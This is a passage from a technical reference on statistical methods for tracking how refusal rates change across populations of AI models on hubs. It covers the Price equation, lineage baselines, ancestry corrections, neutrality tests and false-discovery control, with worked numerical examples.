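Subtracting $\bar{w}\bar{z}$ from both sides turns the left side into mean success times the change in the mean trait. On the right, $E(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z}$ is the covariance of success and trait, which is negative if models with more of the trait have fewer derivatives. The result is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

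Mean success times the change in the mean trait equals the covariance of success and the trait, which measures selection, plus the average of each model's success times the change in its trait during copying.

Consider three parents:

| Parent | Refuses | Number of derivatives | Derivatives refuse | Copying change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 85% | −5 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 75% | −5 |
| C | 40% | 6 | 40% | 0 |

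The parents refuse 70% of harmful requests on average and the nine derivatives refuse 52.8%, a fall of 17.2 points. Mean success is 3. The two terms are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{1 \times 90 + 2 \times 80 + 6 \times 40}{3} - 3 \times 70 \approx -46.7,$$

$$E(w\,\Delta z) = \frac{1 \times (-5) + 2 \times (-5) + 6 \times 0}{3} = -5.$$

Dividing both by 3 gives a fall of 15.6 points from selection and 1.7 from copying, which add up to 17.2 before rounding.

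In this example, every extra ten points of refusal goes with one fewer derivative. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating success to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Here that is −0.1 × 466.7, or −46.7. The formula is exact even if a straight line fits the data badly.

The copying term gives more weight to parents with more derivatives. The derivatives of A and B refuse five points less than their parents, but they make up only three of the nine derivatives. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, also derives a version with an unweighted average of the copying changes. Under that version, copying accounts for 3.3 points of the fall here and selection for 13.9. The unweighted version is convenient if a fine-tuning tool has a known effect on any model. But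 it needs a copying change for every parent, including those that nobody has built on, so the weighted version usually suits a survey better.

Gardner defends the Price equation against critics who call it an empty truism, arguing that its purpose is to define selection, not to predict change. A surveyor can't use it to predict whether C will be as popular next year. Chance can also produce a large selection term, so the surveyor still has to work out how large a term chance alone would produce.

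### What counts as success

Counting derivatives measures success by what developers choose to build on, so a model that millions of people use but nobody modifies scores zero.

When use is measured in downloads or tokens, a model's success is its later share of use divided by its earlier share. In the first example in this reference, strict models fell from 75% of use to 50%, and lenient ones rose from 25% to 50%. Their successes are therefore 2/3 and 2, and the covariance is −10 points, which accounts for the entire fall in the trait's average. Downloading a file copies it exactly, so the copying term is zero unless the surveyor groups a model with its quantized copies. For tokens served through an API, the copying term also includes any changes the provider makes to the model.

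The direction of selection can depend on whether a model's success is measured by its usage or by the number of derivatives built on it. Llama models, for example, had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by early 2026, but developers were still building new derivatives on them. If Llama models refused more than their rivals, selection could favour refusal among developers but act against it among OpenRouter's customers.

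If the surveyor compares whole lineages instead of files, the second term also includes shifts in use within a lineage. Price solved this by applying the equation again inside each group. Frank shows that this splits the second term into selection within groups and a remainder, so the surveyor can separately report selection between lineages, selection within them, and changes introduced in copying.

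### Removals and new base models

Most parent models stay on a hub after they are copied, but the three-parent example compares parents with derivatives as if every parent disappeared. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (Duthie and Luque, 2025) defines success as births minus deaths plus one, so a surviving parent counts as one of its own descendants. A removed model with no derivatives has a success of zero.

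If $b_i$ is a parent's number of new derivatives and $d_i$ is its number of removals, then $w_i = 1 + b_i - d_i$ and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{Cov}(b,z) - \mathrm{Cov}(d,z).$$

The first part shows whether developers build more on models with the trait, and the second shows whether the hub or the owners remove those models more often.

A new base model has no parent in the earlier population, so the original equation has no place for it. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to cover arrivals from outside, and Frank gives a simpler version. If a fraction $p$ of the later population is new and has average trait $\bar{z}_{\text{new}}$, then

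$$\Delta\bar{z} = (1-p)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b,z) - \mathrm{Cov}(d,z) + E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}} + p\,(\bar{z}_{\text{new}} - \bar{z}).$$

Suppose B and C stay on the hub, A's owner deletes it, and a company releases a new base model that refuses 95% of harmful requests. The hub now has twelve models, and their average refusal rate is 57.5%.

| Source of change | Effect on the average (points) |
|---|---|
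| Lenient models had more derivatives | −11.67 |
| The owner removed the strictest parent | −1.67 |
| Derivatives differed from their parents | −1.25 |
| A strict base model arrived | +2.08 |
| **Total** | **−12.50** |

Separating selection from changes introduced in copying requires knowing which models descended from which. In the simple comparison of three parents and nine derivatives, if nobody had recorded C as the parent of its six derivatives, the surveyor would treat those six as new base models. The total change would still be −17.2 points, but arrivals would seem to contribute −20 and selection +4.4. Selection would appear to favour refusal because C, the most popular parent, would seem to have no derivatives. Before publishing a selection term, a surveyor should therefore check whether lenient models are more likely to have missing lineage records.

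### How derivatives differ from their parents

Laufer and colleagues' analysis of 1.86 million models is the largest study of changes introduced in copying on a model hub. They compared models by counting the terms in each one's metadata, giving rare terms more weight, and measuring how similar the weighted counts were. The comparison covered only fine-tunes, because adapters and quantized copies rarely have derivatives of their own and merges have several parents. It used about 191,000 parent–child pairs and a sample from nearly 120 million pairs of siblings (models derived from the same parent).

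Related models were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent, which would be surprising if each derivative changed at random, independently of the others. Suppose each derivative's score differs from its parent's by a shared shift $d$ plus an independent random change with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared difference is then $d^2 + \sigma^2$ between parent and derivative and $2\sigma^2$ between siblings, so siblings are closer only if the size of the shared shift is greater than $\sigma$. For example, if derivatives lose five points on average, with a standard deviation of three, the root-mean-square difference is 5.8 points between parent and derivative and 4.2 between siblings.

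The pattern held for all six combinations of similarity measure and text that Laufer and colleagues tried. But it could arise simply because one developer uploads a batch of nearly identical fine-tunes, and the metadata includes the developer's name.

Several individual traits also changed mostly in one direction:

- **Licences:** When derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence changed licence, they most often switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The Gemma licence forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires developers to pass its terms on, so some of these changes may breach it. The overall trend towards permissive licences has exceptions. In the best-fitting order, the MIT licence comes before one that forbids commercial use.
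- **Languages:** Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives list only a few and tend towards English. There was no comparable shift towards Chinese, even though Chinese developers publish more and more models.
- **Documentation:** A parent's model card, the page that describes it, was about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".
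- **Tasks:** The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single order, broadly from extracting features of text to generating text and then to classification.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures such as demand for English products and a preference for openness. In the Price equation, such pressures belong to the copying term if they affect how developers modify a model, and to the selection term if they affect which model developers start from. The copying term can therefore include deliberate choices. For example, if a developer made five fine-tunes and published only the most compliant, a surveyor who never saw the other four would attribute the effect of that choice to copying.

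The automatically generated cards show how copying can introduce changes in a consistent direction without anyone intending it. They appear only on fine-tunes and adapters, probably because popular training software adds them by default. A widely used training dataset with few refusals could shift behaviour in the same way. Such a shift could build up over generations, and some lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. Most are much shallower, and the fine-tunes included only about 41,000 chains of grandparent, parent and child.

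The study measured what developers write about their models, so it does not show that derivatives refuse less than their parents. A model whose card lists only English may still answer in French, and changing a licence does not change the model's parameters. The study also covers only recorded relationships between models.

But its public dataset could serve as a sampling frame for a study of behaviour that draws derivatives at random and tests each one alongside its parent. A parent with six derivatives would be six times as likely to appear as a parent with one, so the plain average of the differences between derivative and parent would estimate the copying term with the right weights. If those differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, 400 pairs would give a standard error of 0.75 points.

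### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The covariance term shows whether models with a trait are more successful, but not why. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which occurs if individuals with the trait are fitter on average, from selection *for* the trait, which requires that having it makes them fitter.

*From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes Sober's best-known illustration, a toy made of stacked platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. The toy contains balls of several sizes, and the smallest are all green. When a child shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. There was selection of green balls, because those are the ones that got through, but the selection was for small size, because a large green ball would have got stuck.

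Refusal could be like the colour of the balls. If people download small models because they run on ordinary laptops, and small models happen to refuse less, the average refusal rate will fall even if nobody chooses models by how often they refuse. Selection for small size would then result in selection of low refusal.

Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, although selection can happen without eliminating anything. In Luque's alternative, blue balls triple each generation and red balls double. If the first generation has one of each, the sixth has 243 blue and 32 red balls, and none has disappeared. This example is closer to a model hub than the toy is, because an unpopular model can stay online indefinitely while others gain derivatives.

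The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replies that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal claim, which experiments can test. Geneticists can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and see which change affects survival. Researchers could similarly publish small and large models, each in a strict and a lenient version, and compare their downloads. They would need to check that training a model to be lenient had not also changed its abilities.

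### Regression on several traits

Without an experiment, a surveyor can compare models that differ in refusal but are alike in other ways. Evolutionary biologists often do this with a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. It fits an equation that predicts success from several traits at once. With refusal $z$ and size $y$,

$$w = \text{constant} + \beta_z z + \beta_y y + \text{remainder}.$$

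The coefficient $\beta_z$ is the difference in success that goes with one extra point of refusal among models of the same size. Substituting this equation into the covariance term gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \beta_z\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + \beta_y\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,z).$$

The first part is the direct association between refusal and success, and the second is the change in refusal that comes from its association with size.

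Ten models illustrate the difference:

| Type | Models | Refuse | Derivatives per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, lenient | 4 | 50% | 6 |
| Small, strict | 1 | 90% | 6 |
| Large, lenient | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Large, strict | 4 | 90% | 2 |

Lenient models have 5.2 derivatives on average and strict ones have 2.8. The covariance between refusal rate and number of derivatives is −24, and the mean number of derivatives is 4, so selection lowers the average refusal rate by six points. But strict and lenient models of the same size have equally many derivatives on average, so the regression gives $\beta_z = 0$ and attributes all six points to size.

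If each lenient model had one more derivative, the covariance would be −34 and mean success would be 4.5. Selection would then account for a fall of about 7.6 points, of which the regression would attribute 5.3 to size and 2.2 to refusal.

The regression can adjust only for traits the surveyor has measured. Lenient models might also be older, come from better-known developers or have more permissive licences, and any of these could explain their success. If every small model were lenient and every large one strict, no regression could separate the effects of size and leniency, though an experiment could.

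Adding more traits to the regression can also make the estimate worse. People might rate models that refuse less more highly, and high ratings might attract developers. A surveyor who adjusted for ratings would then remove part of the effect of refusing less. A regression meant to estimate refusal's total effect on success should therefore leave out traits that refusal influences.

Repeated rounds of selection and inheritance can also leave traits correlated even when neither affects the other, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution*. If developers kept building on models that were both small and lenient, the two traits could become linked across the hub. Standard methods, which treat selection as a single filter, might then infer a direct causal relationship that doesn't exist. Dai and colleagues' method accounts for this history and needs data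 from only one generation. But it assumes that researchers have measured every relevant trait, and that the inherited factors behind different traits don't influence one another. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because the same parameters can affect both refusal and capability.

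## Baselines: how much change to expect without selection

A survey of refusal would show some change from year to year even if refusal had no bearing on which models people chose. A baseline is an estimate of how large that change would be, and surveyors need three:

- The **measurement baseline** is how far scores move when the models stay the same. It rules out a change in the test.
- The **chance baseline** is how far luck alone could move the population. It rules out chance drift.
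- The **ancestry baseline** allows for models that are alike because they share a parent. It rules out counting one popular ancestor as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

### Retesting models that cannot change

The measurement baseline comes from rerunning a reference panel in every round. Chatbot Arena, a public website, unintentionally provides such a panel. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty barely changed the trend, so voters had probably become harder to please.

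Across the whole site, the share hardly moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. The average model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, but voters' standards had also risen, so the share alone did not show the improvement.

The simplest correction subtracts the panel's change from the population's. Suppose the population's refusal rate falls by six points, with a standard error of 1.5, and the average rate in a panel of 20 checkpoints falls by four. If the checkpoints' changes have a standard deviation of four points, the panel's standard error is $4/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.9$. The corrected fall is two points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.7$, which is weak evidence that the models changed.

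Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 18 models. For each one, they estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the model's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Subtracting the panel's shift works less well when the size of the shift varies between models. A judge that misses one refusal in eight lowers the measured refusal rate by 11 points for a model that refuses 90% of requests, but by only 6 points for one that refuses 50%. The panel therefore needs both strict and lenient models, and the surveyor should correct each new model using panel members with similar scores.

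Some differences between scores are only sampling noise. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 200 fixed questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three successive generations of four open model lines. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points between generations, and almost half of the changes were declines. To estimate how much change noise alone would produce, they pooled each line's results across generations and simulated scores from the pooled rate. The simulated scores differed by an average of 2.22 points. This estimate is rough because the simulation treats answers to the same questions as independent. Fan and colleagues could not make a paired comparison because they had not kept the individual answers.

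### Keeping the panel and its software alive

Models in a monitoring panel can become unavailable over time. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, reports that four of the eight hosted models in one study were withdrawn within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun it. Downloadable models are safer, but only if the surveyor keeps copies. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) left out 11 models from an earlier study because they had disappeared or would not run. Storing copies is practical, since the paper's 305 models took up about 20 terabytes.

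A panel can also become unrepresentative. Checkpoints from 2024 may never produce the mixed answers that a judge scores unreliably in 2026. The surveyor should add some current checkpoints in each round and test old and new members together before retiring any.

A panel of old checkpoints can't reveal leaked test items, because its scores stay the same while newer models that trained on the leaked prompts seem to improve. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for testing models with automated judges, acknowledges the risk of leaks for all but one of its benchmarks. To look for leaks, the surveyor can write some fresh prompts each round and compare refusal rates on the old and fresh prompts. If the panel refuses 70% of the old prompts and 68% of the fresh ones, while new models refuse 85% and 73%, the gap is two points for the panel and twelve for the new models, so a leak could explain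 about ten of those twelve points.

The test software has to last as long as the models. *JudgeArena* warns that scores from different versions of its software mostly won't be comparable. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of reproducibility, recommends fixing the exact version of every software package and recording details such as the drivers and operating system. It found only 33 papers that supported Docker, a tool that bundles a program with the packages it needs. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) points out that such a bundle is not enough if it relies on outside services, models or packages that can change. A good check is to run the archive on a computer with no internet connection. A judge behind an API would fail, which is one reason to keep human-scored anchors like Li's.

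### How far luck can move a population

Under neutral copying, a trait has no connection with which models people copy. The standard version is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which each new generation draws its parents at random from the previous one. If a share $p$ of models is strict and the next generation has $N$ equally popular parents, the standard deviation of the new share is

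$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $N = 50$, this is 5.7 percentage points. Luck also accumulates. After $t$ generations, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^t\right]},$$

or about 11 points after four generations. If strict models refuse 90% of harmful requests and lenient ones 50%, the population's refusal rate would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points after one generation and 4.5 after four.

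When some parents have more derivatives than others, $N$ is the effective number of parents, calculated with Kish's formula. Suppose developers build on 500 base models, each with an independent 80% chance of being strict. If all 500 have equally many derivatives, the share of strict derivatives has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If ten of them have 8% of the derivatives each and the other 490 share the remaining 20%, the effective number is only about 16 and the standard deviation is 10 points. A hub with millions of models can therefore drift a lot by chance if developers build mostly on a few of them.

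*Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) stresses that chance affects every finite population, including those under selection. A change no larger than the chance baseline is therefore compatible with selection but is not evidence for it.

### Tests of neutral copying and their failures

The effective number is often unknown. The Frequency Increment Test, which comes from genetics, avoids the problem by judging how consistent a series of changes is. If a variant's share goes from $p$ to $q$ over a period of length $T$, the test rescales the change as

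$$\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)T}}$$

and uses a t-test to check whether the rescaled changes average zero.

For example, if the share of strict models in five annual surveys is 80%, 74%, 71%, 65% and 60%, the p-value is about 0.008. If the shares are 80%, 65%, 75%, 58% and 60%, the total fall is the same but the p-value is about 0.45, because large swings in both directions suggest that chance has a large effect.

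Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck" (*Evolutionary forces in language change*, 2016). They could reject chance at the 5% level for only six, and about two of 36 tests would reach that level by luck.

Whether the test detects selection on a verb can depend on how researchers divide up time. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, reran the analysis with different periods. The result for "sneak" was significant in almost every version where the periods held similar numbers of words, but in none where they were equally long. In simulations without selection, merging years into longer periods increased false positives. The test also misses selection that reverses direction. A surveyor should choose the interval between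 surveys before seeing the results, then check whether other intervals give the same result.

Other tests look at how popularity is distributed instead of how it changes, and they have their own problems:

- **The choice of statistic matters.** Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, describe prehistoric German pottery that one team judged consistent with neutral copying. Researchers who applied other statistics to the same pottery disagreed.
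- **Popular variants can mislead.** Under neutral copying, variants with ten times as many copies should be about 32 times rarer, up to a cut-off. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, found that popular Australian baby names fitted the neutral prediction but rare ones did not. A survey of only the most popular models could make the same mistake.
- **Age can look like preference.** Kandler, Fogarty and Karsdorp (2023), in *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, simulated people who copied at random, but only from recent arrivals. Neutrality tests can reject random copying in such a population even though nobody prefers any variant. Developers who build mainly on the newest base models could produce the same result.

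These tests of popularity also check whether people choose models at random, which is broader than a survey of refusal needs. People clearly don't choose at random, since they care about price, size and quality, but refusal could still be irrelevant to their choices.

### Shuffling success among comparable models

A permutation test can check whether the selection term of the Price equation for refusal differs from what chance would produce. The surveyor computes the term, then groups parent models that are alike in size, release date and other traits that affect popularity. The surveyor then randomly reassigns the numbers of derivatives among the parents within each group and recomputes the term, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a term at least as far from the shuffled average as the real term is.

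Parents A, B and C from the previous section refused 90%, 80% and 40% of harmful requests and had one, two and six derivatives. Selection seemed to lower the average refusal rate by 15.6 points. But there are only six ways to assign those derivative counts to the parents, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Even a selection term this large is therefore little evidence that refusal rates affected how many derivatives each parent had.

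The result also depends on how models are grouped for shuffling. In the previous section's example of ten models, every small model had six derivatives and every large one had two, so every shuffle within each size gives the same six-point fall as the real data. The fall is therefore no evidence that refusal has an effect beyond that of size.

Like regression, the test can't correct for unmeasured differences, and very narrow groups leave too little to shuffle. It also treats the parents in a group as interchangeable, which is wrong if half of them are close relatives.

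### Three thousand models in sixty families

Related models resemble each other in their metadata, and probably in their behaviour too. If a survey has families of $m$ models and the correlation between scores within a family is $\rho$, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Models in the same family tend to score alike, which increases the variance of the survey's average. With 3,000 models in families of 50 and a correlation of 0.6 within families, the variance is $1 + 49 \times 0.6 = 30.4$ times what it would be if the models were independent. The survey is then only as informative as one of $3{,}000/30.4 \approx 99$ independent models. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is 3.0 points instead of 0.5.

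Ignoring ancestry can also make selection appear to be present when it is not. Suppose the correlation between refusal and downloads across 3,000 models is −0.1. This is more than five standard errors from zero if the models are independent, but only about one if shared ancestry reduces the effective sample size to 99.

A lenient base model with 2,000 lenient descendants should not count as 2,000 successes for leniency, because the descendants may have inherited the trait. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution called independent contrasts, which compares relatives with each other. Two derivatives of one parent started out identical, so any difference between them arose after they split. A surveyor might record that one refuses 20 percentage points less often than its sibling and has five more derivatives of its own. After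 doing the same for many pairs on separate branches of the family tree, the surveyor checks whether the more lenient sibling tends to have more derivatives.

Another method, phylogenetic regression, fits all the models in one equation and gives each pair an expected correlation based on how much ancestry they share. Both methods usually assume that traits change in many small random steps. Refusal may not change this way, because one round of fine-tuning could remove most of it.

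Merged models cause further difficulty because they don't fit on a tree and can confuse methods that infer descent from similarity. The work on *Stemma*, a prototype that infers descent from parameters, included a merge of two fine-tunes of the same model. The merge was closer to the original than either fine-tune was, because averaging had partly cancelled their separate changes. A method that orders generations by distance from the original would place the merge before its parents. Stemma instead looks for a mixture of candidate parents that reproduces the merge. It found 79% of the true parents and no false ones, but was tested on only four merges.

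A surveyor who knows a merged model's parents can assign an expected correlation between the merge and each parent. It is also worth repeating the analysis without merges to see whether they affect the result.

### Recovering missing relatives

When developers don't record a parent, the surveyor may be able to infer the family from behaviour. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrowed from genetics, treating a text's opening as a gene and the model's possible next tokens as versions of that gene. *LLM DNA* compares whole answers instead:

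1. Each model answers the same 600 prompts.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program joins the lists and compresses them to 128 numbers, the model's "DNA".
4. A classifier trained on known pairs uses the DNA of two models to predict whether they are related.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 305 models from 153 organisations. They compared 83 pairs whose relationship was documented on Hugging Face with 83 random pairs. In the main test, the best version had an AUC of 0.992, meaning it scored a related pair above a random one about 99% of the time. PhyloLM's AUC was 0.788. Random pairs are often easy to tell apart, though. Among models that shared Qwen's tokenizer, the same version's AUC fell to 0.944.

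The method also suggested relationships missing from the hub's records. The developers of orca-2-13b and vicuna-7b-v1.1 say they started from Llama but don't name the version. Their DNA places Orca with the Llama chat models and Vicuna with the Llama base models. Other suggestions are less convincing. For example, the paper lists a relationship between Falcon-7B-Instruct and a Qwen coding model, which is probably a false alarm because different organisations developed them.

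Using behaviour to infer ancestry could also hide selection. If people favoured lenient models in several unrelated families, the survivors might behave so similarly that the method grouped them as relatives. Correcting for ancestry would then remove the effect the surveyor was looking for. To reduce this risk, the prompts used to infer ancestry should have nothing to do with refusal. *LLM DNA* works about as well with strings of random words as with ordinary questions, so such prompts are easy to make.

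### When to start the series

Surveyors often want to know whether a trait has changed since some event, such as the release of a popular base model, but nobody measured it beforehand. The answer can then depend on which starting date they choose. If the refusal rate in four successive surveys is 72%, 80%, 75% and 70%, it has fallen by two points since the first survey and by ten since the second.

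Monitoring that starts late can miss a change that is already well under way. The historical texts that Karjus and colleagues reanalysed begin in 1810, and in the first period of the original analysis, "burned" already made up 86% of past-tense uses of "burn". The test found no selection, but it could not have detected any that happened earlier. When they divided the texts into decades, the share of "burned" rose from 36% to 62% to 82% over the first three decades, a rise that was not visible in the longer periods.

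The best starting date is one chosen for a reason unrelated to the results. Chen and colleagues began on 1 May 2023 because Chatbot Arena had added the "both are bad" button two days earlier. Even so, their result for the stronger model's share of decisive votes depends on the period. The share fell in the first few months, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024.

A surveyor can sometimes create the missing baseline for downloadable models by running today's test on old checkpoints. To avoid survivorship bias, the surveyor also needs a list of the models that existed at the time and some record of their use. If a closed model's old versions are no longer available, its series can start no earlier than the first saved answers.

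The surveyor should choose the main starting date before looking at the scores, and also publish results for other reasonable dates. Each date needs its own chance baseline, because random change accumulates over generations. In the example with 50 effective parents, an 11-point fall in the share of strict models is about two standard deviations after one generation, but only about one after four.

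## Screening thousands of models without too many false alarms

A surveyor who compares thousands of models with their baselines will find some that seem to have changed a lot just by chance. Suppose the surveyor tests 10,000 models, comparing API endpoints with their own earlier scores and new derivatives with their parents. Suppose also that 200 of the models have truly shifted, and that each test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

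The surveyor detects about 160 of the 200 shifted models. But 5% of the 9,800 unchanged models also raise alarms, which adds 490 false alarms. About 75% of the 650 alarms are therefore false, even though each test met the usual standard.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a family, a set of tests that the surveyor judges together. It rises quickly with the number of tests, as does the risk from repeated checks of one API model. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that if nothing has changed, the rate exceeds 64% for 20 independent tests at the 5% level and 99% for 100.

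The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ by testing each of $m$ models at the level $\alpha/m$. For 10,000 models and $\alpha = 0.05$, the p-value for each model must be below 0.000005. The power of each test in the example then falls from 80% to about 4%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With $V$ false alarms and $R$ alarms in total, it is

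$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where the maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no alarms. A surveyor who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% gets a longer list of models and expects about a tenth of it to be wrong. These are the approximate results for the 10,000 models:

| Rule | Shifted models found (of 200) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model at 5% | 160 | 490 |
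| Keep the false discovery rate at 10% | 52 | 6 |
| Keep the family-wise error rate at 5% | 8 | 0.05 |

Controlling the false discovery rate is suitable when the goal is to list models for further investigation, but controlling the family-wise error rate is better when even one false accusation would do serious harm.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The second row of the table uses a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The surveyor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

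$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. The surveyor then flags the models with the $k$ smallest p-values. The reasoning is that flagging every p-value up to $t$ produces at most about $mt$ false alarms. If that flags $k$ models, the false share is at most about $mt/k$, and keeping this below $q$ gives the formula.

Here is the procedure for ten models with $q = 5\%$:

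| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below its threshold? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.050 | no | no |

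The procedure flags five models. The third misses its own threshold but is still flagged because the fifth meets its threshold. Without correction, the surveyor would have flagged six models, and with Bonferroni only two.

### When tests depend on one another

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent. It also holds under a form of positive dependence in which a small p-value for an unchanged model never makes small p-values for the other models less likely.

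Tests in a model survey are rarely independent. If every model gets the same new prompts this year and those prompts are harder to recognise as harmful, many refusal rates will fall together. A judge that misclassifies a common phrase will mislabel many models' answers in the same way. Models with a shared ancestor tend to respond similarly. If a surveyor compares fifty derivatives with one parent whose measured score is two points too high by chance, that error alone will make all fifty appear to have lost two points.

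These shared errors mostly push scores in the same direction, so the positive-dependence condition is plausible when the surveyor tests only for a fall in refusal. It may not hold for tests that look for change in either direction or that compare many pairs of models.

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the procedure works under any dependence if the surveyor first divides $q$ by

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}.$$

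This sum is about 2.9 for ten tests and 9.8 for 10,000. The correction is often too cautious to be useful. It flags only one of the ten models above, fewer than Bonferroni does, and would find about 12 of the 200 shifted models instead of 52.

Even when the guarantee holds, the false discovery rate is only an average over many possible surveys. When the tests are strongly dependent, most surveys might have almost no false alarms while a few have hundreds.

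These corrections also deal only with false alarms caused by chance. If a new judge lowers every model's score by one standard error, the share of unchanged models that trigger an alarm at the 5% level rises from 5% to 17%, or about 1,670 models. Multiple-testing corrections can't remove these alarms because the scores really have changed, so the surveyor has to check the reference panel first.

### Corrections tested on language models

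In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests. Without correction, at least one test gave a false alarm in 19.2% of simulations. Independent tests would have given 26.5%, so dependence between the tests lowered the error rate but left it far too high. A Bonferroni correction lowered it to 4.2%. A single omnibus test for any difference among the four models gave a false alarm in 5.2% of simulations.

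Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models with six or seven billion parameters on 1,497 shared questions. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a second, equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the cut-off was 0.0033.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces the evalstats software package and tests eleven strategies for handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, in simulations with 3 to 20 systems. One measure of power was how often a strategy distinguished the best system from all the others. For scores between 0 and 1, the result was 39.3% with Bonferroni, 41.5% with Romano–Wolf and 45.5% with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg has the most power of the three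 because its guarantee against false positives is weaker. Romano–Wolf gains power by resampling the shared questions to estimate how strongly the tests depend on one another.

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions, unless any system has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome, in which case Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which is more cautious. This exception would often apply to refusal tests, since a model that refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests has only two non-refusals. The simulations involved at most 190 pairs, so they are limited evidence about how these methods behave with thousands of models.

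The number of test items mattered far more than the choice of correction. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight instructions for a small model, which takes 28 pairwise comparisons. evalstats ruled out the worst instruction 3% of the time with 20 test items and 97% of the time with 80.

### How many prompts a screen needs

Suppose a model's refusal rate falls from 80% to 70%, and the surveyor sends $n$ independent prompts in each round. The size of the fall in standard errors is

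$$z = \frac{0.80 - 0.70}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n} + \dfrac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}}.$$

With 100 prompts per round, $z$ is about 1.6, and a test at the 5% level would detect the fall only about 38% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, $z$ is about 5.2 and the test would almost always detect it.

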